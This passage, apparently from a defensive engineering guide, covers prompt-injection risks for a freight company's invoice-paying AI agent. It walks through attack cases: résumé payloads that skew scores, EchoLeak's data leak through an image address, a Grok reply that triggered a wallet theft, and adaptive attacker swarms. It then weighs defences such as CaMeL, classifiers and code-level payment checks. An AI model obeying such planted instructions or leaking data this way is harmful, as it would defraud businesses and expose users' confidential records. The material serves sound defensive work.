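The container did not make successful attacks less frequent. About 41% of the attempts on DB-GPT had some unauthorised effect, the highest share of the four. A sandbox also doesn't block wrong answers, such as when a payload in a rate table makes the program report the wrong carrier as the cheapest.

*Design Patterns* also describes a way to keep the model from reading payloads stored in the database. Before seeing any data, the model writes the query and a program that processes the results without returning them to the model. This suits a fixed chart or a comparison of rates, but not a task where the agent must read the results before deciding what to do next.

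To test a sandbox, an engineer runs a harmless program inside it. The program tries to contact a server the company controls, lists every password and key it can find, and saves a file. The engineer then starts a new task and looks for the file. The server should have received nothing, the list should be empty, and the file should be gone.

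## Testing for changes to the form of the output

Other software reads and acts on the example agent's output, most of which is not code. Accounts software reads a verdict on an invoice, a browser displays an answer to a customer, and a warehouse's agent reads an email about a pallet. These programs respond to the form of the output as well as its content. A program that pays whenever a certain field contains "approved" will pay even if the approval is false. A payload can therefore do harm by changing a field, adding an image or breaking the layout, even if the agent makes only the tool calls the user asked for.

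### A verdict that a program acts on

Suppose the agent compares each invoice with the delivery record and returns a score from 0 (no evidence of delivery) to 4 (full evidence). The accounts software pays invoices that score 3 or above, so a dishonest carrier only has to raise the score to 3 to be paid.

Job applicants already try something similar. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy studied a system at Indeed, the job site they work for. It labels each résumé from 0 to 4 on each of an employer's criteria, with 0 meaning no evidence. They found real résumés with instructions to AI in tiny white text, and in 2025 they tested how well such instructions work. The system used a feature that guarantees answers in a fixed schema, which specifies the fields and their allowed values, so the false labels that the instructions produced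 all fit the schema.

The study combined 10 payloads, 5 models, 12 prompt arrangements and 2 response formats, for 1,200 experiments. Each experiment covered 485 criteria, and an attack counted as successful if it significantly reduced the share of 0 labels.

| Model | Experiments in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 52.1% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9.6% |
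| o4-mini | 0.8% |

These figures are shares of experiments, not of résumés, so they can't be compared with the attack success rates on AgentDojo. The models are also too old for the ranking to help a buyer.

Akdemir and Levy compared two response formats. When the model returned only the labels, 182 of 600 attacks succeeded. Adding a yes-or-no field for whether the résumé contained an attempted attack reduced that to 135 of 600. The field is easy to add, but it cut successful attacks by only about a quarter. The best prompt arrangement put tags and explicit warnings around the résumé, and only 2 of 50 attacks succeeded in either format. Akdemir and Levy have not yet measured how their defences affect the overall quality of the labels.

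A claim that the chief executive had personally vetted the candidate succeeded in 46.7% of experiments, compared with 8.3% for a story about the candidate's charity work. The freight company's test should therefore include an invoice remark claiming the finance director's approval.

The tester can use the same method of scoring a set of invoices with and without the payload, then comparing the scores. A single changed score is weak evidence, because models sometimes score the same text differently on a second run.

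### An answer that loads an image

Chat windows and mail programs often display an agent's answer as a web page. An image in the answer can leak data through the image's web address, as in the attack on Ramp's spreadsheets. Microsoft (2025) explains that an image can leak data without any action by the user, while a link leaks data only if the user clicks it.

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from the published findings of Aim Security, which discovered it:

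1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains a payload.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about some internal matter, and Copilot retrieves the email along with confidential documents.
3. Copilot writes an answer containing an image whose address includes details from those documents.
4. The employee's program requests the image, which sends the details to the attacker's server.

Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. In its notice of June 11, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything. EchoLeak therefore shows that the attack worked on a widely used product, but it is not known to have been used for theft.

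Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (GCVE, 2025). Microsoft classed it as a failure to neutralise special elements in output that another component uses. That category fits the freight company's problem well because it covers both the model that writes the answer and the program that displays it.

A year later, the security company Varonis found a similar flaw, called SearchLeak, in Copilot's search feature. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, one click could make the feature send out data in an image address. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it.

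In the freight company's parcel chat, a driver's remark could serve the same role as the email. Row-level permissions would limit the leak to the records of the customer who asked.

A tester plants a harmless request for an image from a server the company controls, then asks the chat about the parcel. The chat fails the test if the server logs any request for the image, even if no image appeared on the screen.

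### An answer that another agent obeys

In May 2026, one of Grok's replies on X led to a theft from its Bankrbot wallet, even though Grok had no payment tool. The reply tagged Bankrbot and asked for a transfer, which is how Bankrbot takes orders. CryptoSlate points out that the risk arose only once the text reached a bot that could move money.

BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes the Bankr team's explanation that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet. Bankrbot correctly attributed the reply to that account but wrongly treated the account's posts as the owner's wishes. Nobody at xAI, Grok's developer, administered the wallet.

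The attacker had also given the wallet a membership token that unlocked Bankrbot's full transfer features, so an outsider could both expand what the wallet could do and trigger the transfer. The partial refund may not have been voluntary. A group representing the token's community said the attacker offered it only after the community had obtained his personal details.

There had been a warning before the theft. OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025) records that Grok issued 17 tokens through Bankrbot in March 2025, after which the developers stopped Grok from using the service. This was probably the block they later left out of the rewrite. After the theft, they restored a stricter version and added a setting that lets account holders disable all actions triggered by replies on X. The setting is the better fix because a block on Grok doesn't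 stop other chatbots from triggering actions.

The freight company could pass on such an attack as well as receive one. If its agent summarises a carrier's remark in an email to a warehouse, the email comes from the company's genuine address. A warehouse agent that accepts orders by email might then release a pallet because of a sentence the carrier wrote. The warehouse should accept release orders only through a separate, authenticated channel with fixed fields, and treat emails only as information.

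The tester can put a harmless instruction in a delivery remark, such as telling a dummy warehouse agent to log a test code. If the example agent summarises the remark and the dummy agent logs the code, the company has the same weakness.

### An answer that the program cannot read

A program that expects JSON sometimes receives an apology, an incomplete object or nothing. Its developers have to decide how it handles these cases, and several convenient choices are unsafe, such as filling a missing field with a default, searching the text for something that looks like an amount, or repairing the JSON and continuing.

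An agent's answer might contain a field that approves an invoice and then one that places it on hold. If the answer is cut off between the two and the program reading it treats a missing hold as "no hold", the program pays an invoice that the complete answer would have put on hold. A payload could cause this without changing the agent's verdict, by making the answer long enough to be cut off.

In *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) cut tool calls short at ten points and gave the truncated calls to six parsers. When the cut fell inside the number 12, a lenient parser from LangChain returned 1, while strict parsers in Python and Go rejected the input. The study tested parsers and not a complete attack, but a parser that reads 12 pallets as 1 could cause trouble in a warehouse.

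Malformed answers are rare enough that developers may never see their fallback code run. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models by asking for JSON answers to 5,000 questions about written passages. Six models always produced JSON that a program could parse, and 19, including those six, failed less than 2% of the time. Of the other two, only gpt-oss-20b has a published failure rate, which is 13.2%. Nobody was attacking these models, so an attacker may well be able to cause failures more often.

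An engineer can test the fallback without a model by giving the receiving program prepared answers that are empty, cut short, in the wrong notation or missing a field. The test passes if the program makes no payment for any of them.

### How constrained decoding works

Developers can prevent most malformed answers with constrained decoding, which restricts the tokens that a model can generate. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer it in their structured-output modes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the procedure:

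1. Before generation starts, software converts the schema into a set of states, such as "inside the amount field", and lists the tokens that can legally come next in each state.
2. At each step, the software looks up the set of legal tokens, *M*, for the text so far.
3. It gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one.
4. It selects a token, updates the state and repeats the process.

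If P(*v*) is the model's original probability for token *v*, the new probability is

P′(*v*) = P(*v*) / *Z* if *v* is in *M*, and 0 otherwise,

where *Z* is the sum of the original probabilities of all the tokens in *M*.

Suppose an invoice is for $1,840, but a payload pushes the model toward reporting $18,400. At the amount field, the model assigns 54% probability to 18400, 6% to 1840 and 40% to a quotation mark, which would turn the amount into text. (Real models may split these numbers into several tokens.) The schema requires a number, so the quotation mark's probability becomes zero. The remaining probabilities sum to *Z* = 0.60, and dividing each by *Z* gives 90% for 18400 and 10% for 1840.

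The false amount was nine times as likely as the true one before the rescaling, and it still is. Dividing both probabilities by the same *Z* cannot change their ratio. The agent will probably write this:

`{"invoice": "4471", "amount": 18400, "currency": "USD"}`

The output contains every field, every type is correct, and any JSON parser will accept it. The example agent's $2,000 limit would block the payment, but not a payment of $1,840 for a $184 invoice. The limit also does not prevent a false amount from appearing in a report or a cash forecast.

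### Valid answers with wrong values

Constrained decoding corrects some values. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks. Two of the models wrote the prices on a receipt as text, and constrained decoding turned them into correct numbers. With constrained decoding, all five models produced valid answers every time. But when a task required a web search and an email, the smallest model requested only the search, and this incomplete answer was valid because the schema accepted a single call.

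Enforcing the schema has no benefit when a model already writes valid calls. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested tool calls on four models. Enforcement did not change the accuracy of the Llama and Mistral models, because their format was already perfect. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of calls in valid form by 15.5 percentage points, but the share of correct calls by only 5.5 points.

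Singh and colleagues found that models often put wrong values in correctly formatted output, even without an attacker. GPT-5.4's answers matched the schema 99.97% of the time, but only 82.5% of their values were correct, and the best model reached 83.0%. The scoring was strict, so "United States" counted as wrong where the expected answer was "American". The questions were about encyclopaedia text, so the error rate on invoices could be quite different. One of the tested models belongs to the researchers' company, though it did not come first.

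Another test ran three models on meeting transcripts with and without schema enforcement. Enforcement changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. Surprisingly, GPT-5.4 produced valid answers less often with enforcement (80.8%) than without it (86.9%). The 2,048-token limit on answers may be part of the reason. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that constrained decoding guarantees the form of completed output but does not ensure that the model finishes. A company that uses it therefore still has to handle malformed answers.

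Constrained decoding can also make a wrong answer more likely. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) explains that after each token, the method checks whether a valid ending exists, but not how likely the model is to write it.

For example, a decision field might allow only "pay" or "hold". Without constraints, the model starts with "pay" 80% of the time and writes "hold" the other 20%, but in 95% of the cases where it starts with "pay", it continues with "only after a clerk has checked". A plain "pay" therefore has a probability of 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04, compared with 0.20 for "hold", so among valid answers "hold" should be chosen five times in six. With constrained decoding, the model still starts with "pay" 80% of the time, but the schema forces it to stop there. The company would then pay four in five of these invoices, although without constraints the model would have held most of them or sent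 them to a clerk.

The company can reduce this risk by including a value such as "refer to clerk". It should also allow an empty value for information that an invoice may not contain, because otherwise the model has to invent one.

### Fixed schemas without extra fields

The first repair is a schema that lists every field, makes each one required and rejects any others. JSON Schema, the usual language for such schemas, accepts unlisted fields unless the developer prohibits them. An attacker could use an unlisted field to pass a discount or a second account number to a program that recognises the field. Wherever possible, fields should hold a number, an identifier or a choice from a short list, because a free-text field can carry instructions to another agent.

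Ordinary code should validate the answer again after the model finishes. *ExtractBench* found that each provider supports only part of JSON Schema, so the provider may not enforce every rule the company needs. A check on a tool call is sound only if the software runs exactly the call it checked. The software should therefore parse each call once, keep only the fields in the schema, and use that result for both the check and the action. This design stopped all 7,412 crafted inputs in Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's tests.

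Fixed fields also make it easier to find out what went wrong. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) used software to check records of agents' work for broken rules. The software detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. When the agents recorded authorisations and important actions in explicit fields instead of ordinary sentences, the detection rate rose to 79.8%, with only slightly more false alarms.

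### Values from the source records

A schema cannot correct the $18,400, so code should look up the amount from the invoice's identifier, as in the repair for forged records.

Code can also reach verdicts by checking whether a carrier is on the approved list, whether a parcel has arrived and whether the invoice matches the agreed rate. If the decision rests on these checks instead of the agent's score, a payload that raises the score doesn't change the outcome.

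Some values have no record to check against. If the agent is the first to read a new carrier's PDF invoice, code can confirm that the charges add up to the total. This catches a misread digit, but not a dishonest carrier whose false charges add up. A clerk should compare the agent's figures with the PDF before the amount enters the accounts. A clerk should also make judgements such as whether a photograph shows real damage, with the agent's opinion as advice.

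### No automatic images or links

The parcel chat should display the agent's answers as plain text. Customers may still want a tracking link or a photograph of the delivered parcel, and code can add both using the parcel number, so the model doesn't write the URLs.

If the company wants more formatting, Reddy and Gujral recommend a restricted form of Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, and an allowlist of web addresses. They also recommend a strict content security policy, which tells the browser which servers a page can contact. The policy should name only the servers the chat needs, without wildcards that admit whole groups of sites. Reddy and Gujral did not reproduce the EchoLeak attack, so their assessment of which defence would stop which step is theoretical.

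Many chat windows display an answer while the model is still writing it. SearchLeak is a good reason to check the whole answer before displaying any of it, even though customers then wait a few seconds longer.

Emails need separate treatment because the company does not control the recipient's mail program. The agent's emails should be in plain text. Many mail programs turn a plain web address into a link, so code should also remove any web address that it did not add itself.

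### Refusing malformed answers

If an answer does not match the schema, the program should take no action. It should not guess a missing value, repair broken JSON or accept an answer that reached the length limit. It can ask the model to try once more under the same schema and, if that fails, send the invoice to a clerk, who should see the original document and not the failed answer.

For a company that handles 200 invoices a week, a failure rate of 2% would mean four extra invoices for the clerk to check. A sudden increase is worth investigating, particularly if the failures involve one carrier, because someone may be testing payloads.

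Refusal gives an attacker a way to cause delays. If the agent processes all 200 invoices in one run with a single answer, one payload can spoil that answer and delay every carrier's payment. If each invoice has a separate run, the attacker delays only their own payment.

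## Choosing defences in and around the model

Stripping invisible characters or blocking images closes only one route into or out of an agent. More general defences are meant to stop injected instructions in any form. Some train the model to ignore such instructions, some add a classifier before or after the model, and others restructure the agent so that untrusted text cannot add a step to its work.

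The *Landscape* survey by Wang and colleagues classifies 41 defences, 33 of which need extra computation. None of the 41 protects against a payload that only makes the agent stall, so a hostile carrier could still delay payments.

### Training the model

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to rank the roles in its chat template. Developers write conversations in which messages of different rank conflict, such as one where a user asks the model to check an invoice that contains an instruction to pay a fee. Training rewards the model for checking the invoice and penalises it for paying the fee. This defence comes with the model, so customers have nothing to install, but they cannot inspect or adjust the training.

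The method assumes that the model can tell whose message it is reading, but forged markers and imitated writing styles undermine that ability. A model may also refuse an injected request only because the request looks harmful, which makes it hard to tell how well the training has worked. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested models with harmless injected requests, as Edelman and colleagues did.

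StruQ and SecAlign train a model to separate instructions from data. StruQ puts the instruction and the data in separate parts of a fixed format and removes the format's delimiters from the data. It then fine-tunes the model on examples where the data contains an instruction and the correct response ignores it. SecAlign trains on pairs of responses to the same input, one that does the intended task and one that obeys the injected instruction, and makes the first more likely relative to the second.

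Both methods require fine-tuning, so they suit companies that run their own models. They also assume that any instruction in the data is unwanted. That is true of most invoices, but delivery notes often contain instructions the agent should take into account, such as a request to use the rear entrance.

When a company starts from a public model, attackers can also download that model and use its weights to search for payloads. Kurakin and colleagues note that these searches work less well on larger and newer models.

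### Classifiers before and after the model

An input classifier examines text before the model acts on it. An output classifier examines the model's tool calls and can stop them before the software executes them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes both. Small detectors called probes inspect tool results in many of the company's products. A setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attacker has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

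Suppose the model follows 5% of payloads, and the input and output classifiers each miss 20%. If these failures were independent, the attack success rate would be 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 0.2%. But they may not be independent. A polite remark about new bank details resembles ordinary business, and so does the resulting payment, so both classifiers can miss the same attack. If they miss every payload that misleads the model, the rate stays at 5%.

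Input classifiers rely on attacks looking different from normal data, and their false positives delay genuine invoices. Most cannot isolate the offending sentence, since only 6 of the 41 defences in the *Landscape* survey work on a segment of text or anything smaller. The rest treat larger units as a whole, so the company may lose a legitimate invoice along with the payload.

Output classifiers assume that the user's request shows which actions are appropriate, so they have little to go on when the request is open-ended.

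Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes a similar combination of a trained model, classifiers and safeguards elsewhere in the system. Its stated aim is to make attacks more difficult and expensive, a more modest goal than preventing them.

### Fixing the plan before reading

An agent can also choose its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. For a request to pay invoice 4471, the plan might be to fetch the invoice, check the delivery and make the payment. If the invoice contains an instruction to send a pallet to another warehouse, the agent won't carry it out, because the plan has no such step. The agent can still pay the wrong account if the invoice contains a false account number.

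The Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that this protects the plan's control flow (which steps the agent takes) but not the data flow (which values go into those steps).

These designs take a good deal of engineering and restrict what the agent can do. For example, a planner that cannot read the inbox cannot decide what to do about its contents. Wang and colleagues found that 34 of the 41 defences cannot support tasks in which the user wants the agent to act on what it finds.

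### One invoice payment through CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 design, adds a record of where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* describes two labels on every value, one listing its sources and the other listing the readers who may receive it. Ordinary software attaches the labels and checks them before each tool call.

Suppose an employee asks the example agent to pay invoice 4471 from Harlow Haulage, an invented carrier:

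1. The privileged model sees the request and the list of tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the text with the carrier's email as its source.
3. The program passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns an amount and an account number. A payload in the remarks can change either value, but it cannot reach the privileged model or add a tool call.
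4. The interpreter gives both values the same source label as the email.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the company's policy. In this example, the amount may come from an invoice, but the account number may come only from the user or the accounts system. The interpreter refuses the payment.

A better program would take the carrier's name from the employee's request and use it to look up the account number. The policy would then give these results:

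| Value in the payment call | Sources | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Account number read from the invoice | Carrier's email | Refuse |
| Account number looked up by the carrier name in the email | Carrier's email, accounts system | Refuse |
| Account number looked up by the carrier name in the request | Employee, accounts system | Allow |
| Amount of $1,840 read from the invoice | Carrier's email | Allow, as it is under $2,000 |

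The second row depends on how labels combine. If the program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

Sources(*z*) = Sources(*x*) ∪ Sources(*y*) and Readers(*z*) = Readers(*x*) ∩ Readers(*y*).

The account number in that row is genuine, but the email determined whose account was selected. Without the combined label, a payload could redirect the payment to another approved carrier by changing the name. The rule for readers similarly protects confidential data. If only the customer and the delivering carrier may read an address, any message that includes it can go only to them, whatever recipient a payload specifies.

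CaMeL does not verify that a value is true. A false amount read from the invoice still has a permitted source, so the payment goes through if it is under the limit. The labels must also be accurate for each field, which depends on the inventory of who can write to that field.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. However, AgentDojo suits this kind of defence because, as Wang and colleagues point out, its user requests mostly specify the whole task in advance.

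With CaMeL, the company also needs an interpreter, plus a policy for every sensitive tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some features of Python, such as its error handling, make it difficult to prove in advance how information will flow through a program. But CaMeL doesn't need access to a model's weights, so it can work with a vendor's model.

### Eight defences on tasks that depend on reading

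Real payment work often depends on what the agent reads. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark for such tasks, called AgentPI, and published it in February 2026. It has five kinds of attack:

- **Action switching** makes the agent call a different tool from the one the user named.
- **Parameter manipulation** puts a false value, such as an account number, into the right tool call.
- **Branch divergence** supplies a false fact so that the agent takes the wrong side of an if-then instruction.
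- **Reasoning corruption** interferes with a calculation or comparison.
- **Delegation exploitation** abuses a request to follow the instructions in a particular document.

They tested eight defences on GPT-4o-mini, and measured how long the agent took compared with an undefended one:

| Defence | Method | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after the tool result | 105% |
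| Delimiters | Marks where untrusted data starts and ends | 94% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the text before the model acts on it | 97% |
| Instruction | Warns the model in the prompt | 95% |
| Tool filter | Removes tools that the user's request does not need | 84% |
| Task Shield | Uses a model to check each action against the user's task | 311% |
| Melon | Runs the step again with the user's request masked, and compares the tool calls | 192% |
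| Progent | Checks each tool call against a policy | 79% |

No defence was both secure and fast while keeping the agent useful. The four methods that only change the text added little overhead and left the agent about as useful as before, but they gave almost no protection. Progent and Melon reduced action switching and delegation exploitation to nearly zero. However, Progent was fast only because it refused early, and the agent using it completed fewer than 30% of its ordinary tasks.

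The result for parameter manipulation matters most to the freight company, whose main worry is a false account number in a genuine payment. Neither Progent nor Melon improved significantly on the undefended agent against parameter manipulation, branch divergence or reasoning corruption. These defences check whether an action is allowed, and the agent is allowed to pay invoices.

GPT-4o-mini is an old model, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The running times are likely to stay relevant for longer, because a defence that calls a second model at every step will be slow with any model. AgentPI did not test StruQ, SecAlign or CaMeL. CaMeL's labels directly address parameter manipulation, but Wang and colleagues class CaMeL among the defences that support only tasks specified in advance.

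### The case that newer models resist most injections

Some developers and commentators consider prompt injection largely under control for the best models. Their evidence comes mainly from tests by Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in which people attack leading models. Its benchmark uses 1,804 of the successful attacks in 37 scenarios, some involving unwanted payments.

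In Anthropic's card from September 2026, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. No attack succeeded in the tool-use scenarios, which are closest to the freight company's agent, or in any of the 110 scenarios in a separate browser test with auto mode on. The card predates the current model, which Anthropic announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

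Google's recent models also do well. Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, report that attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competitions succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. They also tried Siren, the only openly available adaptive attacker. It broke only 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash, so published attacks seem to go out of date quickly.

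OpenAI's results are more mixed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported in August that few direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6, but that attacks through tools and external content succeeded more often. These indirect attacks are the greater threat to the freight company.

Not all recent models resist prompt injection well. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) reports an attack success rate of 33% on AgentDojo, so buyers have good reason to compare models before choosing one.

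Anthropic also argues that its hardest tests exaggerate the danger. A real attacker usually cannot practise on the target's own system, and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection.

### The case that resistance to known attacks guarantees nothing

One objection to these figures is that they cover only attacks that were already known. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve defences against attackers that revised their payloads in response to the defence, and reports that success rates rose from nearly 0% to over 90%. Anthropic cites the paper when it warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security. OpenAI described its test of GPT-5.2 as covering "known prompt injection attacks".

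Adding new attacks to a benchmark can change how resistant a model appears. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8% for the same model, after the company added 670 attacks and nine scenarios. The later test also passed some requests to an older model, but Anthropic found that this did not weaken resistance on the benchmark.

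The difference is much larger when the attacker improves. Gray Swan trained two versions of an automated attacker, called Shade, and gave each 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended reasoning:

| Model | Original attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with input probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
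| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Anyone who chose Opus 5 based on the first column would have been badly misled. The probes helped considerably, but the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios on Fable 5.1.

Shade had an advantage that few criminals could have, because it trained on the same scenarios that it attacked. Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in the second column hit Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that answers when a safety classifier blocks Fable. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable answered itself led to a successful attack. That is encouraging for Fable, but the freight company may still get answers from Opus 4.8, so it should ask its vendor about such substitutions.

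Kurakin and colleagues used a swarm of 16 agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. While the target model was doing one job, such as booking a tutor, the attackers tried to make it call an unrelated tool with the right values. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the swarm succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320. It succeeded against the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 99% of scenarios.

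Weaker Gemini models almost never broke Argon within 150 attempts, so an unchanged defence may weaken as attackers get access to better models. Argon was particularly good at making the unwanted tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task. An attacker could do the same in an email to a freight agent by presenting a small payment as a condition for releasing a shipment.

The swarm also learned from one scenario to the next. When the swarm could save successful strategies, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood all 150 attempts in 5% of scenarios, compared with 35% when the swarm started with no strategies and saved none.

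Google's defences outside the model were off in these tests, and the attackers received a score after each attempt. In a smaller test with those defences on, a different attacker, GLM-5.3, broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 queries. That rate is low, but it might still be enough for an attacker who could steal $2,000 each time.

### Repeated attempts and the choice of model

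Part of the disagreement is about how many chances an attacker gets. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) lists Anthropic's attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63.0% after 100. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which is about 99% when *p* is 4.7% and *k* is 100. The measured rate after 100 attempts is lower, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, but it is still more than 13 times the rate for a single attempt.

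A model's resistance to injection also depends on the type of work. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment, but 78.6% had succeeded by the 200th attempt when the model operated a graphical interface. Newer models are not always safer. Outside researchers cited in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were worse at blocking injections than before, and that the system card reported this beneath a reassuring headline.

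The optimists are probably right about most of the attacks an invoice agent will face this year, since the payloads found so far in real emails and web pages are fairly crude. But the sceptics have the better argument about what a company should allow the agent to do, because emailing the example agent is free and an attacker who receives a payment knows that the payload worked. At a success rate of 0.1%, a thousand emails would produce about one success. Kurakin and colleagues also conclude that companies should not rely only on training the model.

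### Matching defences to the three families

The freight company should start with a model that resists adaptive attackers well and turn on the vendor's classifiers, because both are cheap. For routine payments, where the employee can name the invoice, it should set the agent's plan in advance. An ordinary agent with no payment tool can keep handling open-ended work, such as sorting the inbox.

A full version of CaMeL makes more sense for an agent that combines many sources and tools. The example agent has only a few dangerous values, chiefly the account number, the amount and the delivery address. Authorization checks in ordinary code can cover those with much less overhead.

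| Defence | Imitated formatting | Inserted code | Changed output | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-hierarchy training | Resists many false instructions, but not forged records | No help if the model innocently copies the code | Helps when an instruction causes the change | A suitable model from a vendor |
| StruQ or SecAlign | Same | Same | Same | Control of the model's weights, and fine-tuning |
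| Input classifier | Catches familiar disguises | Catches some code, but may miss it in logs or data | Catches familiar instructions | Extra computation, and staff to review false alarms |
| Output classifier | Catches actions that do not suit the request | Can catch dangerous commands | Misses a false value in an expected action | Extra computation, and a specific request |
| Plan fixed in advance | Prevents extra steps, but not false values | Prevents extra commands, but not code inside a value | Little help | Tasks that the user can specify beforehand |
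| Second model without tools | Keeps false instructions away from the planner | Keeps planted commands away from the planner, but not code inside a value | Little help, as the second model can return false values | A redesigned agent |
| CaMeL | Also blocks values from the wrong source | Can keep untrusted values out of an interpreter | Limits where a value can go, but not whether it is true | A redesigned agent, accurate labels and a policy for each tool |

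## Enforcing payment rules outside the model

An authorization check is ordinary code between the agent and the payment system. It allows or refuses each payment the agent requests according to fixed rules. The check contains no language model, so a payload that takes over the agent has no effect on the rules. However, the check can enforce only the rules someone has written, and a payment can satisfy all of them and still be wrong.

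### Five rules for each payment

The example agent's only rule so far is the $2,000 limit per invoice, which does not cap the number of payments. The freight company needs a fuller set:

| Rule | What the code checks |
|---|---|
| Recipient | The account number is the one on file for the approved carrier |
| Amount | The payment is at most $2,000, and no more than the agreed rate plus any surcharges the contract allows |
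| Daily total | Today's payments, including this one, come to at most $30,000 |
| Duplicate | The company has not already paid for this shipment |
| Purpose | The invoice is for a shipment that the company ordered and that has arrived |

The code compares the invoice identifier, account number and amount in the agent's call with the company's records. It never reads the conversation, where an attacker may have written that the finance director approved the payment. It also ignores any reason the agent gives, because a payload could have supplied that too.

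The stricter tool recommended against forged records accepts only the identifier. The advantage of accepting all three values is that a mismatch with the records warns the company that something may have misled the agent.

Suppose the company has paid $21,300 today when the agent reaches three invoices from Harlow Haulage. Invoice 4471 is an ordinary bill for $1,840. Invoice 4482 is for $1,250, and its remarks field contains new bank details and a fake tool result confirming that the company has verified them. Invoice 4490 charges $1,840 for the same shipment as invoice 4471. The agent requests all three payments.

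| Rule | Invoice 4471 | Invoice 4482 | Invoice 4490 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Pass | Fail: account not on file | Pass |
| Amount | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Daily total | Pass: $23,140 | Pass: would be $24,390 | Pass: would be $24,980 |
| Duplicate | Pass | Pass | Fail: shipment already paid |
| Purpose | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Decision | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |

The forged verification in invoice 4482 has no effect, because the code looks up the account number independently. Invoice 4490 would get past a duplicate rule that compared only invoice numbers. A second invoice for one shipment can be legitimate, for example after a failed delivery, so a clerk should review it before the company rejects it.

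### Leaving no way around the check

The check protects only the payments that pass through it, so the agent should have no bank password, payment key, shell or logged-in browser that would let it reach the bank by another route. It should also be unable to edit the records that the check reads. Otherwise a payload could make the agent change Harlow Haulage's account number and then request a payment that passes every rule.

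Two copies of the agent might request payment of invoice 4471 at the same moment. If the code checks both requests before it records either payment, it finds the invoice unpaid both times and pays it twice. The check on the daily total can fail in the same way.

Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, measured how often double payment occurs. With two processes handling payments, it occurred in 30% of trials when the gap between checking and recording was 0.1 milliseconds, and in 57% when the gap was 2 milliseconds. It occurred every time when Louck synchronised the requests, and never with a single process.

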